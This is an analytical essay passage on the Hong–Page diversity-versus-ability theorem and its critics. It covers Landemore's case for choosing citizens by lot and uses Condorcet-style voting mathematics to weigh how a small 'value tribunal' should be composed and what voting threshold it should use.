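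Thompson also objects, and coverage does not answer this, that one could rename Hong and Page's measure "hostility", since it records how much two lists disagree, and then announce that hostility trumps ability. Grim and colleagues reply that the same complaint would apply to almost any computational model in the social sciences. They are probably right, but then all such models need separate evidence that their numbers correspond to something in people.

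The likeness of the best solvers is also partly an artefact of the pool, which contains every set of three steps in all six possible orders. A solver with good steps therefore shares them with five others that will often score well too, whereas few employers have applicants who are so nearly identical. On the first landscape that Grim and colleagues list, the nine best solvers use three sets of steps in various orders (4, 5 and 12, then 2, 4 and 12, then 4, 6 and 12), so they have only five step sizes between them.

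### High scores and skill

Grim and colleagues object to others' use of the result as an argument against experts. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who took Hong and Page to show that diverse non-experts do better than experts at solving many problems. An expert should do well on more than one problem. For example, someone who can judge the fuel efficiency of this year's cars should be able to judge next year's.

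On random landscapes, the best solvers have no such skill. Steps 4 and 12 appear in all nine of the best solvers on the first landscape, but in none of the best nine on either of the next two. Grim and colleagues suggest calling these solvers the "luckiest".

Grim, Singer and colleagues made the landscapes smoother so that skill could make a difference. For a smoothness of *x*, the computer jumps ahead by a random distance between 1 and 2*x*, gives that point a random score, joins it to the last such point with a straight slope, and repeats this all the way round the ring. They also tested all 1,320 solvers on pairs of landscapes with the same smoothness and measured the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none. *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the figures.

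| Smoothness | Correlation between a solver's scores on two landscapes | Higher-scoring group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 0.16 | random |
| 1 | 0.89 | random |
| 2 | 0.96 | random |
| 3 | 0.98 | random |
| 4 | 0.98 | crossover |
| 6 | 0.98 | best |
| 10 | 0.97 | best |

The best solvers outperform random groups at a smoothness of 4 or more, but their lead is small. At a smoothness of 6, they average 0.760 and the random groups 0.756, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both scores are well below those on random landscapes, because smoothing also widens the valleys, and a solver whose longest step is 12 often cannot cross them.

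In Grim and colleagues' model, a group of real experts can lose to a random group, though only over a narrow range of smoothness. Their table shows that at a smoothness of 2 or 3, a solver's score on one landscape predicts its score on another almost perfectly, and the random groups still win. This does not quite fit their conclusion that diversity beats ability only where it is doubtful that the ability is real expertise.

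On smooth landscapes, nearly all the best solvers include steps of 1 and 12. A step of 1 lets a solver climb the slope it is on, and a step of 12 gives it the best chance of crossing a valley. But nine solvers that all have these two steps gain little from working together.

### Larger pools and mixed groups

The crossover at 4 depends on the other settings. At a smoothness of 8, the best solvers win when the longest possible step is 12, but random groups win when it is 24. Grim and colleagues' rough rule is that random groups win when the longest step is at least three times the smoothness. If the possible steps represent ways of approaching a problem, diversity helps more when there are more of them. Increasing the group size also favours random groups over groups of the best solvers.

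Group members can take turns searching, or they can all search at once from the same point, move together to the best point anyone found, and search again. Hong and Page wrote that their results did not seem to depend on which method the group used. Grim and colleagues found that the method does affect the results, and that searching at once favours random groups.

In the earlier version of the paper, groups of nine that searched simultaneously did better with a mix of the best solvers and randomly chosen ones than with only one kind, at every smoothness tested. Groups with three or four of the best solvers scored highest. When solvers worked in a relay on smooth landscapes, the ideal number rose to about seven or eight, but a group made up entirely of the best solvers still did worse. A mixed group would therefore usually serve an organisation better than either the best solvers alone or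 a random group.

### Can the ring measure the trade-off?

Samuli Reijula and Jaakko Kuorikoski doubt that the original model can show anything about diversity and ability. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022), they restate two objections they first made in 2021 and add a third.

The first is that the random groups have nearly every available step size. With 12 step sizes and ten members, almost half of all random groups have the full set, and only 13% lack two or more. (They write "more than two", but the figure fits two or more.) A group with every step size would beat the best solvers, however well the best solvers' few step sizes suited the problem. Ten people on a real committee rarely have every known way of thinking about a question.

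The second objection is that random landscapes contain no pattern for a skilled solver to exploit, as Grim and colleagues had also noticed. To add one, Reijula and Kuorikoski lay a "stairway" over the random scores. This is a series of rising points that a solver can climb only if it has the right steps. Groups of the best solvers then generally beat random groups when the groups are small and the stairway needs few different steps. Random groups have a slight advantage when the groups are large and the stairway needs many different steps.

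Their third objection concerns an older model that Hong and Page published in 2001 and that Page often uses to explain the idea. In it, an answer is a string of yes-or-no decisions, and a heuristic reverses some of them. Reijula and Kuorikoski programmed this model and found no consistent difference between random groups and groups of the best solvers once they varied the starting point and the order of the heuristics. They think this is because repeating a reversal undoes it, so searches are short and never get far from where they began.

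Random groups also win without a full set of tools, which weakens the first objection. When Grim and colleagues raised the longest step to 24, nine random solvers would have had about 17 of the 24 step sizes on average, and they still did better at a smoothness of 8. However, 17 of 24 is still a large share. Reijula and Kuorikoski think diversity probably helps, but they argue that these models cannot show when it helps enough to make up for lower ability.

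### Misunderstandings between members

Solvers on the ring never misunderstand one another, and each knows exactly where the last one stopped. In *Comments on “Expertise versus Diversity across Epistemic Landscapes”*, a response to the work of Grim and colleagues, the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson says that adding a member can never make a group in these models worse. This is slightly too strong, since a newcomer may lead the others to a lower peak than they would otherwise have found, but newcomers never confuse the others or waste their time.

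Hong and Page acknowledged that their model left out communication, and that people who see a problem differently may have trouble understanding each other's solutions. Hankins and colleagues added this difficulty to the ring model. In one version, the next solver starts some distance from where the previous one stopped, and this error grows with the difference between the two solvers. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (10, 1, 7) differ by 9, 1 and 4, which adds up to 14, and the error is half of that, or 7. If the first solver stops at point 2, the second starts from point 9.

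With errors of this kind, random groups working in relay did worse than the best solvers at every smoothness that Hankins and colleagues tried. The best solvers resemble each other, so they make smaller errors when they mishear one another, and in a relay each new error builds on the previous ones. Random groups lost much less when everyone searched at once, because the members then share one error per round. Searching at once, which suits diverse groups in Grim and colleagues' simulations, therefore also protects them better against these errors.

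When Hankins and colleagues made the errors random, relay groups of randomly chosen solvers sometimes gained ground on the best solvers. The researchers say there is no obvious mechanism for this. Some of these errors may act more like restarting the search elsewhere than like misunderstandings. In one version, as they describe it, the position heard follows an exponential distribution whose mean is the true position. The standard deviation of such a distribution equals its mean, so a solver who reports point 1,000 will typically be misheard by hundreds of points.

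Errors might help for a more general reason. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, reviewed several families of models, including Hong and Page's. They argue that groups find better answers whenever something keeps different answers under consideration for longer, and imperfect copying can do that. This takes more time, which could easily outweigh the gain for a body with a deadline.

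### Groups of artificial agents

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that deep scientific breakthroughs will come from groups of differing AI agents, not from a single superintelligent one. Their argument relies partly on Hong and Page, who they say proved that cognitively diverse groups can be expected to outperform expert groups on difficult enough problems.

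The theorem does not show that, and Singer, with Grim and others, warned in 2019 against reading the result as a finding about experts. But the argument about AI does not depend on the theorem. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that a model asked to criticise its own work will tend to have the same gaps it had when producing it. This correlated error is a good reason to add a second model with different gaps. They describe three ways to make agents differ. A developer can sample less likely outputs from one model, instruct copies of it to reason as, say, an economist and a political theorist, or use models with different training data or designs. They expect the last to make the deepest difference, though they ran no experiment to test this. On the ring, it would correspond to adding new step sizes instead of reordering the old ones.

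They also expect AI teams to avoid most of the drawbacks of diversity, since differences in training cause no personal friction. But the absence of friction doesn't rule out misunderstanding, which caused the harm in Hankins and colleagues' simulations.

Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, studied something closer to this second problem. Their agents, which are simple optimising programs and not language models, worked in groups of 2 to 16 on 30 mathematical tasks. Meluso and colleagues varied how many of the other agents each agent could interpret. They call an agent a generalist if it can interpret many others and a specialist if it can interpret few.

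These differences hardly mattered on average across all the tasks, but they mattered a great deal on particular kinds of task. Generalists did better when the hard part was generating new solutions, choosing among options or coordinating decisions. Groups of specialists with a few generalists as mediators did better when agents had to balance conflicting objectives. Meluso and colleagues suggest that agents who all understand one another may settle too early on a poor compromise.

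The results also depended on how widely each agent could search at each step. In groups of eight with a wide search, specialists with no links scored 0.956, against 0.896 for a group in which everyone could interpret everyone. With a very narrow search, the specialists scored 0.628 and the fully linked group 0.674. These results suggest that the best make-up of an artificial group depends on the task as much here as it does on the ring. They do not compare diversity with ability, however, because the agents do not differ in the way that Hong and Page's solvers do.

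### What kind of landscape a moral question would be

These results could apply to a value tribunal only if it drafts rules and improves them, instead of only deciding what to admit or exclude. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes separate simulations for choices between two options. The tribunal's members would also have to agree on how good each draft is. Smaldino and colleagues list such agreement among the core assumptions of all the models they reviewed, but *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* argues that this assumption often fails even in science.

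Suppose both conditions hold, and the tribunal is drafting a rule about which groups may have resources to punish wrongdoers. A limit of eleven years is about as good or bad as a limit of ten, so the landscape is smooth there. But replacing "for a fixed term" with "without end" matters enormously, though it changes only a few words. Whether the landscape as a whole is smooth depends partly on which drafts one counts as neighbours. A lawyer might count two rules as neighbours because their wording is similar, while a theologian might place them far apart because they imply different views of the soul.

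The simulations suggest that if moral questions resemble smooth landscapes and there are few useful ways of thinking about them, the tribunal should consist mostly of people who have judged well before. If moral questions resemble random landscapes, or if there are many useful ways of thinking about them, the tribunal's members should be chosen to cover a wide range of ways of thinking. If the members search simultaneously, the tribunal should combine both approaches.

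Mayo-Wilson compares the problem to choosing a party of explorers for the American West in the late eighteenth century. The right party depends on how rugged the country is, which is part of what the explorers are going out to discover. It also depends on how many different methods of exploring people have. The model draws solvers from every possible list of steps, but real people share schools, professions and social backgrounds, and their methods may cover only a small part of what is possible. He was writing about science, where experience sometimes helps. For instance, medical researchers know the usual shape of the curve relating a drug's dose to its effect.

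There is much less evidence about whether skill in judging one moral question carries over to others. Grim and colleagues could measure how far skill carries over from one landscape to another because the computer had given every point a score. To do the same for moral judgement, researchers would need to find out whether people who judged well about slavery, for example, also judged well about torture or the treatment of animals. That requires agreed right answers to many moral questions, including some still in dispute, and nobody has a list of them.

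## Landemore's argument from the theorem to democracy

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Hélène Landemore of Yale defends democracy on the grounds that the many can be expected to decide better than a clever few, because more people bring more ways of thinking. Landemore (2012), in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, applies the same reasoning to parliaments and concludes that their members should be chosen by lottery. She describes this argument as purely a priori. It concerns an idealised assembly, and she leaves open how closely real assemblies resemble it.

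Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Nobody can foresee all the problems that a political body will face during its term.
2. So nobody can tell in advance whose way of thinking those problems will call for.
3. Including everyone brings in the most cognitive diversity. If there are too many people for a discussion, a random sample is the best substitute.
4. Cognitive diversity matters more than individual ability, as long as the members are reasonably competent.
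5. So more inclusive bodies make better decisions, other things being equal.

Hong and Page supply only the fourth step. The argument also relies heavily on the condition that other things are equal, because Landemore sets aside the extra time and misunderstanding that diversity can bring, and assumes that the members share a goal.

Her main example is a series of muggings on a bridge in New Haven, Connecticut. The neighbours and the city first tried a parked police car, but the muggers came back whenever it left. Someone then suggested lighting the bridge. A city technician explained that a high-voltage system under the bridge made electric lights difficult, so someone else proposed solar lamps. The city's accountant said they cost too much, and another participant suggested using federal stimulus money. The city installed three lamps, and Landemore had heard of no further muggings there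 by November 2010.

As Landemore says, the group did better than the police alone. But a random draw of New Haven residents would probably have included neither the technician nor the accountant, who were useful because they knew about this bridge and this budget. Landemore also imagines a team of code-breakers that includes a poet and a crossword specialist, and admits in a footnote that she chose them for traits that seem relevant to codes. Both examples support matching a mixed group to a known problem, which her conclusion does not recommend.

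The neighbours also recognised each better idea when they heard it. Landemore calls the assumption that people can do this an "oracle". In a 2014 reply to critics, she compared it to a logic puzzle that people get wrong about 90% of the time, but they recognise the right answer about 95% of the time once someone explains it. Benson, in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, objects that relying on an oracle underestimates the complexity of political problems. Moral problems may be harder still, since someone who thinks the wicked deserve endless pain may hear every argument against that view and not change their mind.

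### Numbers and lotteries

Landemore extends Hong and Page's result into what she calls the "Numbers Trumps Ability Theorem". She reasons that if twelve people are more cognitively diverse than one, then 43, 123 or 500 are more diverse still. A larger group is therefore likely to be smarter even if the new members lower its average ability, at least up to a point.

Romaniega points out that this is a conjecture, not a theorem, and Landemore herself says that diversity will not always increase with numbers. In *No-Bullshit Democracy*, Farrell (2023) presents a paper he wrote with Hugo Mercier and Melissa Schwartzberg. The paper notes that Hong and Page predicted in 2021 that larger groups would not necessarily solve problems better, and it cites research in which communication got worse as groups grew.

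Landemore accepts that discussion breaks down in a very large group, so participants have to be selected. She thinks elections are a poor way to select them because they favour the rich and the educated, and because people who run for office tend to have similar personalities. An elected chamber may therefore have able members who think alike. A chamber chosen by lottery has only average ability, but it reproduces the public's variety of thinking on a small scale. She also wants regular turnover, because people who govern together for long enough end up thinking the same way.

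Seeking out people who think unusually might work better. Landemore finds this appealing in principle but unworkable, because of the uncertainty in her first premise. If she knew that a parliament would face only economic problems, she would want it to include Keynesians, monetarists and members of the free-market Austrian school. But a chamber full of economists and environmentalists might understand little about the lives of poor single mothers.

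She doubts demographic quotas for the same reason. She writes that it is "silly at best, essentializing at worst" to try to predict whether a black single mother or a white farmer will contribute more on topics nobody has yet chosen. She thinks cognitive diversity probably correlates with sex, ethnicity and class, and that quotas may be better than nothing where a true lottery is impossible, but she doubts that the hope of better decisions is a good reason to adopt them. Her argument, the best-known democratic argument built on Hong and Page's theorem, therefore gives little support to choosing a tribunal's members by demographic group.

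### Does diversity matter more than ability?

Romaniega accuses Landemore of misstating the theorem. Landemore lists four conditions, following Page's book, and calls them fairly reasonable. She leaves out the assumption that extra copies of the best solver add nothing. She also replaces the requirement that no solver ever makes an answer worse with a much milder one, that members be "relatively smart". The result she then calls amazing, that a random group can beat "a bunch of Einsteins", depends on the missing assumption about copies.

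Romaniega is right about this, and his criticism removes the mathematical support for the fourth premise. He also finds a contradiction. Landemore writes that deliberation rarely produces unanimity, but a group that meets the theorem's conditions always ends in agreement. She could answer that she uses the model only as a benchmark that real assemblies approach without reaching. But the theorem doesn't cover groups that only come close to meeting its conditions, so she would need other evidence that such groups still outperform the able.

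He also uses her uncertainty premise against her, arguing that if nobody knows what problems are coming, it would be prudent to choose people competent enough to handle whatever arrives. Her framework would then support including everyone above some threshold of ability, which is a form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. This is a fair reply, but it requires measuring people's ability at problems that nobody can yet describe, which is possible only if ability carries over from one kind of problem to another.

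In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018) tested Landemore's claims on the ring model. The results on random landscapes support her. A group built to cover as many step sizes as possible did best. Groups of nine with at least six randomly chosen members did about as well as one another. Replacing more of the random members with top scorers made the group steadily worse, and the group made up entirely of top scorers came last.

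However, top scores on random landscapes are mostly luck. On smoother landscapes, where top scores reflect something more like expertise, the results often went against Landemore. In most of the settings used to compare mixed groups, any group with at least one top scorer did better than the group with maximum diversity.

Group size also mattered. Groups of three top scorers beat groups of three random solvers in the vast majority of settings, which weakens any argument from the model for a very small mixed panel. Holman and colleagues conclude that modelling alone cannot show whether experts or randomly chosen people should decide. Either side can get the answer it wants by choosing the smoothness, the group size and the way members work together, and nobody has measured which settings fit politics.

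### Brennan's case against ordinary voters

The philosopher Jason Brennan disputes the premise that citizens are competent enough. In Farrell's account of his earlier work, Brennan considers the electorate "systematically incompetent" and divides most voters into ignorant "hobbits" and fanatical "hooligans". His possible remedies include an exam for voters and extra votes for university graduates. He and Landemore debated the issue in a joint book, *Debating Democracy* (2021), where he also questions whether ordinary citizens can deliberate well.

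In *Response to Brennan*, a chapter of that book, Landemore says Brennan concedes that democracy is still the best regime around and that randomly selected citizens should be part of the solution. He would have these citizens design a questionnaire to help determine how much each person's vote counts. Landemore considers this too elitist and unlikely to work, and says it neglects existing experiments.

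Landemore replies more specifically to the charge of ignorance. She argues that political quizzes test what journalists and policy analysts need to know, and that nobody has shown that people who fail them want worse policies. She adds that a member of a small assembly has more influence than one voter among millions, and so more reason to study an issue. This seems right, and it applies even more strongly to a tribunal of nine. It is a weaker answer to fanaticism, because a seat on a tribunal also gives a fanatic more reason to fight.

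Farrell and his co-authors think Brennan misreads the psychology. People are biased towards their own side, but they can reject bad arguments from that side and change their minds when they hear good ones from the other. Brennan cites Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group's obviously false answers. Farrell and his co-authors reply that practically nobody did so when they could answer privately. They don't think this vindicates Landemore either. They argue that how well groups reason depends on how they are organised, and that researchers should find out when democratic decisions fail as well as when they succeed.

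Landemore also argues against excluding people from decisions. In her model, discussion filters out bad reasoning, so one more uninformed voice can delay the outcome but cannot "pollute" it. This assumes that discussion works as a filter, and Romaniega objects that she gives no evidence for it. In his own model, described earlier, a single member who sometimes makes things worse can leave the group stuck on a poor answer. Landemore also argues that an epistocracy will sooner or later face a problem on which it needs the people it excluded. This is plausible, although she doesn't estimate how often it would happen or how much harm it would do.

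### Evidence from citizens' assemblies

Landemore's latest book, *Politics Without Politicians* (2026), proposes replacing elected legislators altogether with citizens chosen by lot. In a review of the book, *Can We Save Democracy?*, Nwanevu (2026) shows that Landemore still relies on Page and on a version of the code-breaking example. She now also draws on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people spend several weekends or longer hearing from experts and drafting proposals.

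In *What If We Fired All the Politicians?*, her summary of the book, Landemore writes that the OECD has documented nearly 800 deliberative bodies chosen by lot. She claims that citizens' assemblies often make better recommendations than elected politicians and win more public acceptance. Her examples include a French convention on climate change that proposed 149 measures as alternatives to President Macron's carbon tax. She also counts it as an advantage that large assemblies include every group in proportion to its size, so that half the members are women. Demographic resemblance is more prominent here than in her 2012 paper, although it still results from the lottery and not from a theory about what each group knows.

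Nwanevu finds more modest claims in the book itself, where Landemore describes the French proposals as "comparable" to what a parliament might have produced. She describes a constitution drafted with Iceland's citizens as "not strikingly better" than the experts' drafts, though better in some crucial ways. Even a clearly better result might be due to the assemblies' working conditions and not to the lottery, since their members had facilitators, expert witnesses and no elections to worry about. A fairer test would give a group of politicians the same conditions and the same question.

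The closest case to a value tribunal is a French assembly of 185 randomly chosen citizens who deliberated on end-of-life care. Porter, in *Policy by the People*, finds Landemore's account of it inspiring because the members worked hard to learn the facts and treated one another with respect when they disagreed about right and wrong. He also says that the moral questions had no single correct answer. If he is right, the assembly may have been fair and thoughtful, but it could not have been more accurate than a parliament. If some answers were better than others, the members' good conduct is encouraging but doesn't show that they found the better ones.

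### A small body with a known question

The parliament in Landemore's argument might face a war one year and a banking crisis the next, whereas a value tribunal always decides whether some value is too abhorrent to receive a share. This difference matters because Landemore concedes that if we could guess a body's problems accurately enough, we should generally give extra seats to unusual perspectives. She gives the example of a 2001 deliberative poll in Australia about the future of Aboriginal people, who made up less than 3% of the population. The organisers gave them a larger share of the places so that they would form a critical mass. She treats this poll as an exception because the topic and the minority whose perspective mattered were both known in advance.

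A tribunal meets the first of these conditions better than the second. A tribunal ruling on a petition to punish enemies forever might benefit from including a survivor of torture, a prison doctor and someone who believes in hell. If the next petition concerned the treatment of digital minds, it would probably need different people. Some of the uncertainty that Landemore describes therefore remains for a standing tribunal, but most of it disappears when a tribunal is convened for a single case. Landemore briefly considers a separate assembly for every issue, but sets the idea aside because she wants to keep a central legislature, a reason that doesn't apply to a tribunal.

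The case for a lottery is also weaker when the panel is small. A random assembly of 150 would include no one from a group that makes up 3% of the population only about 1% of the time, but for a random panel of nine the figure is 76%. Landemore imagines a country in which a quarter of the people are white supremacists, and calculates that they would win a majority in a random assembly of 50 only 0.0038% of the time. With a new draw every four years, it would take 72,924 years for the chance of at least one such majority to reach 50%. On a panel of nine, they would win a majority in 4.9% of draws, and the chance of at least one would reach 50% in about 55 years. Screening the candidates would prevent this, but whoever did the screening would already be deciding which values are abhorrent.

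The theorem also cannot help with a choice between admitting and excluding a value. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* shows that decisions with two options cannot satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

Landemore's criticism of elections holds up better, and it may apply even more strongly to appointments. Whoever appoints a tribunal will probably choose people who seem sensible to them, and may therefore pass on their own blind spots. One remedy is to reserve some seats for people with perspectives relevant to the case, and fill those seats by lot from those who qualify. The appointing body would still decide which perspectives count, but it could no longer pick the individuals it found most agreeable. Her argument for turnover also applies to tribunals, because members who serve together for decades may become as uniform as any political class.

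## Formal results for yes-or-no rulings

John Weymark showed in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* that the Hong–Page theorem cannot cover a choice between admitting and excluding a value. The theorem assumes that no solver makes an answer worse, so every solver who starts at the right answer stays there. It also assumes that at least one solver moves away from the wrong answer, and with only two answers, that solver must move to the right one. That solver therefore ends at the right answer from either starting point. But the theorem also requires every solver to fail from at least one starting point, so its assumptions contradict each other.

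A third option removes the contradiction. Suppose the tribunal can also admit a value on conditions, and that for one particular value, full admission is the best answer, conditional admission is second best and exclusion is worst. One member moves from exclusion to conditional admission and stops there. Another cannot move from exclusion but can move from conditional to full admission. Each fails alone when starting from exclusion, but together they always reach full admission.

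Defenders of the theorem can therefore reply that a tribunal drafts a whole list of excluded values, or a boundary between tolerable and abhorrent ones. With 20 contested values there are 2²⁰ possible lists, more than a million. This is correct, but the theorem's assumptions about the members are then very strong. Suppose that every mistake counts equally and a draft contains only one. The only better list is the perfect one, so some member must be able to find and correct that mistake, whichever of the 20 values it concerns. Between them, the members must already know the right answer for all 20 values, and no member may ever make the list worse.

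Having a few more options may not help much either. In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, Duijf (2026) mentions a simulation of Hong and Page's ring with only ten points. Diverse and expert teams of nine did equally well at every level of smoothness he tried, presumably because nine solvers can reach almost any of ten points.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics of yes-or-no votes begins with Condorcet. His result, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, assumes that all voters have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that each voter is right or wrong independently of the others. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority of an odd-numbered group is right rises as the group grows and approaches 100%.

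If nine members each wrongly condemn a tolerable value with probability 0.3, and they err independently, the chance that exactly *k* of them condemn it is C(9, *k*) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7⁹⁻ᵏ, where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of nine. The chances for five or more add up to 0.099, so a majority of nine is wrong about 10% of the time, compared with 30% for a single member and less than 2% for a majority of 25. Romaniega considers this theorem much more valuable than Hong and Page's, because nobody could fully see its conclusion without the mathematics.

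The same arithmetic works against a group whose members are more often wrong than right. If each member of a nine-person group has a 0.6 probability of wrongly condemning a value, the probability that a majority does so is 0.73. Most members could easily be wrong about a harmless value that most people find repellent.

The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this answer can depend on a standard a society has constructed for itself, rather than on moral facts independent of human beings, as long as the standard existed before the tribunal voted.

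### Errors that members share

Now suppose that whenever one of the nine members wrongly condemns a value, they all do. The chance of a wrong ruling is then 0.3, the same as for a single member, whether the tribunal needs five votes, six or nine.

A secret ballot stops members from copying one another's votes, but they may still have read the same petition, learned the same concepts or heard the same misleading testimony. Such influences, which the encyclopedia calls common causes, usually push errors in the same direction.

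Most tribunals would fall between full independence and fully shared error. Suppose the nine members still wrongly condemn tolerable values 30% of the time on average, but a quarter of these values are especially misleading, perhaps because they involve practices that disgust nearly everyone. Each member condemns a misleading value with probability 0.9 and any other with probability 0.1. A majority now condemns wrongly 25% of the time, compared with 10% if errors were fully independent. Requiring six votes lowers this only to 24.8%, and even requiring all nine lowers it only to 9.7%. A tribunal of a thousand deciding by majority would also be wrong 25% of the time, because it would nearly always condemn the misleading values.

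Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that real juries face a limit of this kind. However large and competent a jury is, its majority can at best approach the reliability of the evidence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, for example, having more jurors look at the same hair will not correct the mistake. Even a unanimous verdict from an enormous jury may fail to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt if that standard is strict enough. A mixed tribunal might raise this limit if its members bring evidence that a uniform one would never have heard, such as what a condemned practice is like for those who live by it.

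Condorcet's conclusion is hard to defend in full. Votes are independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences several voters at once. But some of the resulting situations will be misleading, meaning that voters are usually wrong in them. The encyclopedia describes a theorem that avoids this problem by assuming only that voters face easy situations at least as often as equally difficult ones. Larger groups are then still more reliable, but their reliability levels off below certainty, at 75% in the example above.

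In this framework, diversity means that members' errors are less correlated, not that members differ in ability, since people can be equally accurate for different reasons. Adding less able members can help or harm. If three independent members are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. Adding two independent members who are each right 60% of the time reduces that to 94.3%, while adding two who are each right 80% of the time raises it to 98.0%. The two new members improve the majority's accuracy only if each is right more than 75% of the time.

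How much ability is a given amount of independence worth? Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, answers this for voters who may follow an opinion leader. Each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise votes on their own judgement. Left to themselves, voters are on average more likely to back the right option than any wrong one, by a margin Δp. Suppose that one group raises this margin by λ, while another reduces its copying by ε. Karge's condition for the second group to do better is

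ε ≥ λ(1 − π) / (1 + Δp).

With a margin of 0.5 and a copying rate of 0.2, raising the margin to 0.6 helps about as much as cutting the copying rate to 0.147. So a small gain in independence can make up for a larger loss of ability. However, the condition compares the minimum chance of success that Karge can guarantee each group, and the group with the higher minimum may not actually do better. Karge also assumes that voters' own judgements are independent, so the model leaves out members who make the same mistake without copying anyone. That is probably the greater danger for a tribunal whose members grew up in one culture.

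### How many votes to require

Raising the number of votes needed to exclude a value makes wrongful exclusions rarer and wrongful admissions more common. Suppose each of the nine members independently condemns a tolerable value with probability 0.3 and an abhorrent one with probability 0.8.

| Votes needed to exclude | Chance of excluding a tolerable value | Chance of excluding an abhorrent value | Chance of admitting an abhorrent value |
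|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.099 | 0.980 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 0.025 | 0.914 | 0.086 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.738 | 0.262 |
| 8 | 0.0004 | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| 9 | 0.00002 | 0.134 | 0.866 |

A unanimity rule almost never excludes a tolerable value, but it admits most abhorrent ones. The best threshold depends on how common abhorrent values are and how much worse it is to admit one than to exclude a tolerable one. If 10 in every 100 values are abhorrent, raising the threshold from five votes to six prevents 6.6 wrongful exclusions and adds 0.66 wrongful admissions. Raising it from six to seven prevents 1.9 and adds 1.8. Six votes is therefore best if a wrongful admission is between about 1.07 and 10 times as bad as a wrongful exclusion. Admitting a wish to punish people for ever may well be more than ten times as bad, and in that case a simple majority or an even lower threshold is better.

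In a mixed tribunal, a high threshold also blocks bans that only one tradition supports. Suppose three traditions each supply three members, and only one tradition regards cremation as abhorrent. A nine-member tribunal drawn wholly from that tradition would ban cremation unanimously, but in the mixed tribunal the ban gets three votes and fails. If two traditions object, the ban gets six votes, enough to pass under a six-vote rule but not a seven-vote rule. If all three object, the ban gets all nine votes and passes at any threshold.

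The mixed tribunal can reach the right ruling on cremation without any of its members having thought about it more wisely. Mixing therefore protects abhorrent practices equally well. If only one tradition has recognised that a practice is abhorrent, the vote to exclude it also fails by three to six. A uniform tribunal from a randomly chosen tradition would have a one in three chance of rightly excluding that practice, and a one in three chance of wrongly banning cremation. Mixing the members reduces both chances to zero. If every tradition accepts an abhorrent practice, as many cultures once accepted slavery, the mixed tribunal admits it too.

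The figures for high thresholds also depend on members voting as they privately judge, and under a unanimity rule they may have reason not to. A member who thinks a value tolerable can reason that their vote matters only if the other eight vote to condemn it. Eight condemnations and one private doubt are about 730 times as likely with an abhorrent value as with a tolerable one, so the doubter should vote to condemn. If the others reason the same way, the rule protects tolerable values much less than the table suggests. As Dewan recounts in *When Consensus Acquits*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that requiring unanimity can convict the innocent.

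Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, study groups whose members want the same thing but differ in ability. They find that under a rule requiring more than a simple majority, honest voting is rational only if no other such rule would serve the group better. In the example above, the six-vote rule meets this condition if all members rate the badness of a wrongful admission between 1.07 and 10.

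Dewan studies the Sanhedrin, the court of Talmudic law that tried the gravest cases before 23 or 71 judges. Under one of its rules, the accused went free if every judge voted to convict. Dewan explains the rule as a defence against a ruler or faction that takes over the court and dictates a unanimous conviction whatever the facts. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has captured the nine-member tribunal in this way. A unanimous condemnation is then only about 14 times as likely if the value is abhorrent as if it is tolerable. An eight-to-one vote to condemn is still about 730 times as likely, because a captured tribunal would have no dissenter.

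A captor who knew this could try to arrange a token dissent, though Dewan argues that this would be harder than forcing unanimity. A prejudice that all members share would have much the same effect as capture if it led them to condemn a value whether or not that value was abhorrent. Agreement in a mixed tribunal is stronger evidence than agreement in a uniform one only to the extent that the mixture makes such a prejudice less likely.

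### Averaging members' estimates

Instead of voting, members could rate each value on a scale, with positive scores for tolerable values and negative scores for abhorrent ones, and the tribunal could take the average. Hong and Page have another result that applies here, the Diversity Prediction Theorem. It states that

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates.

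The variance, which measures diversity, is the average squared difference between the members' estimates and the group's average. The theorem can be proved by writing each member's error as their difference from the group's average plus the group's error, then squaring this sum and averaging over the members. The cross terms cancel because differences from an average add up to zero.

Suppose the true score is 10 and three members estimate 2, 3 and 4. The table shows what happens when a fourth member joins.

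| Estimates | Group's average | Members' average squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 49.67 | 0.67 | 49 |
| 2, 3, 4, 9 | 4.5 | 37.5 | 7.25 | 30.25 |
| 2, 3, 4, 17 | 6.5 | 49.5 | 37.25 | 12.25 |
| 2, 3, 4, −8 | 0.25 | 118.25 | 23.19 | 95.06 |

The newcomer who says 17 is off by 7, about as much as the original members, but helps the group more than the one who says 9 because this error is in the opposite direction and cancels some of the others'. The newcomer who says −8 also adds more variance than the one who says 9, but almost doubles the group's squared error. It is therefore no use choosing members because they disagree with the rest, unless there is some reason to think that their disagreement points towards the truth.

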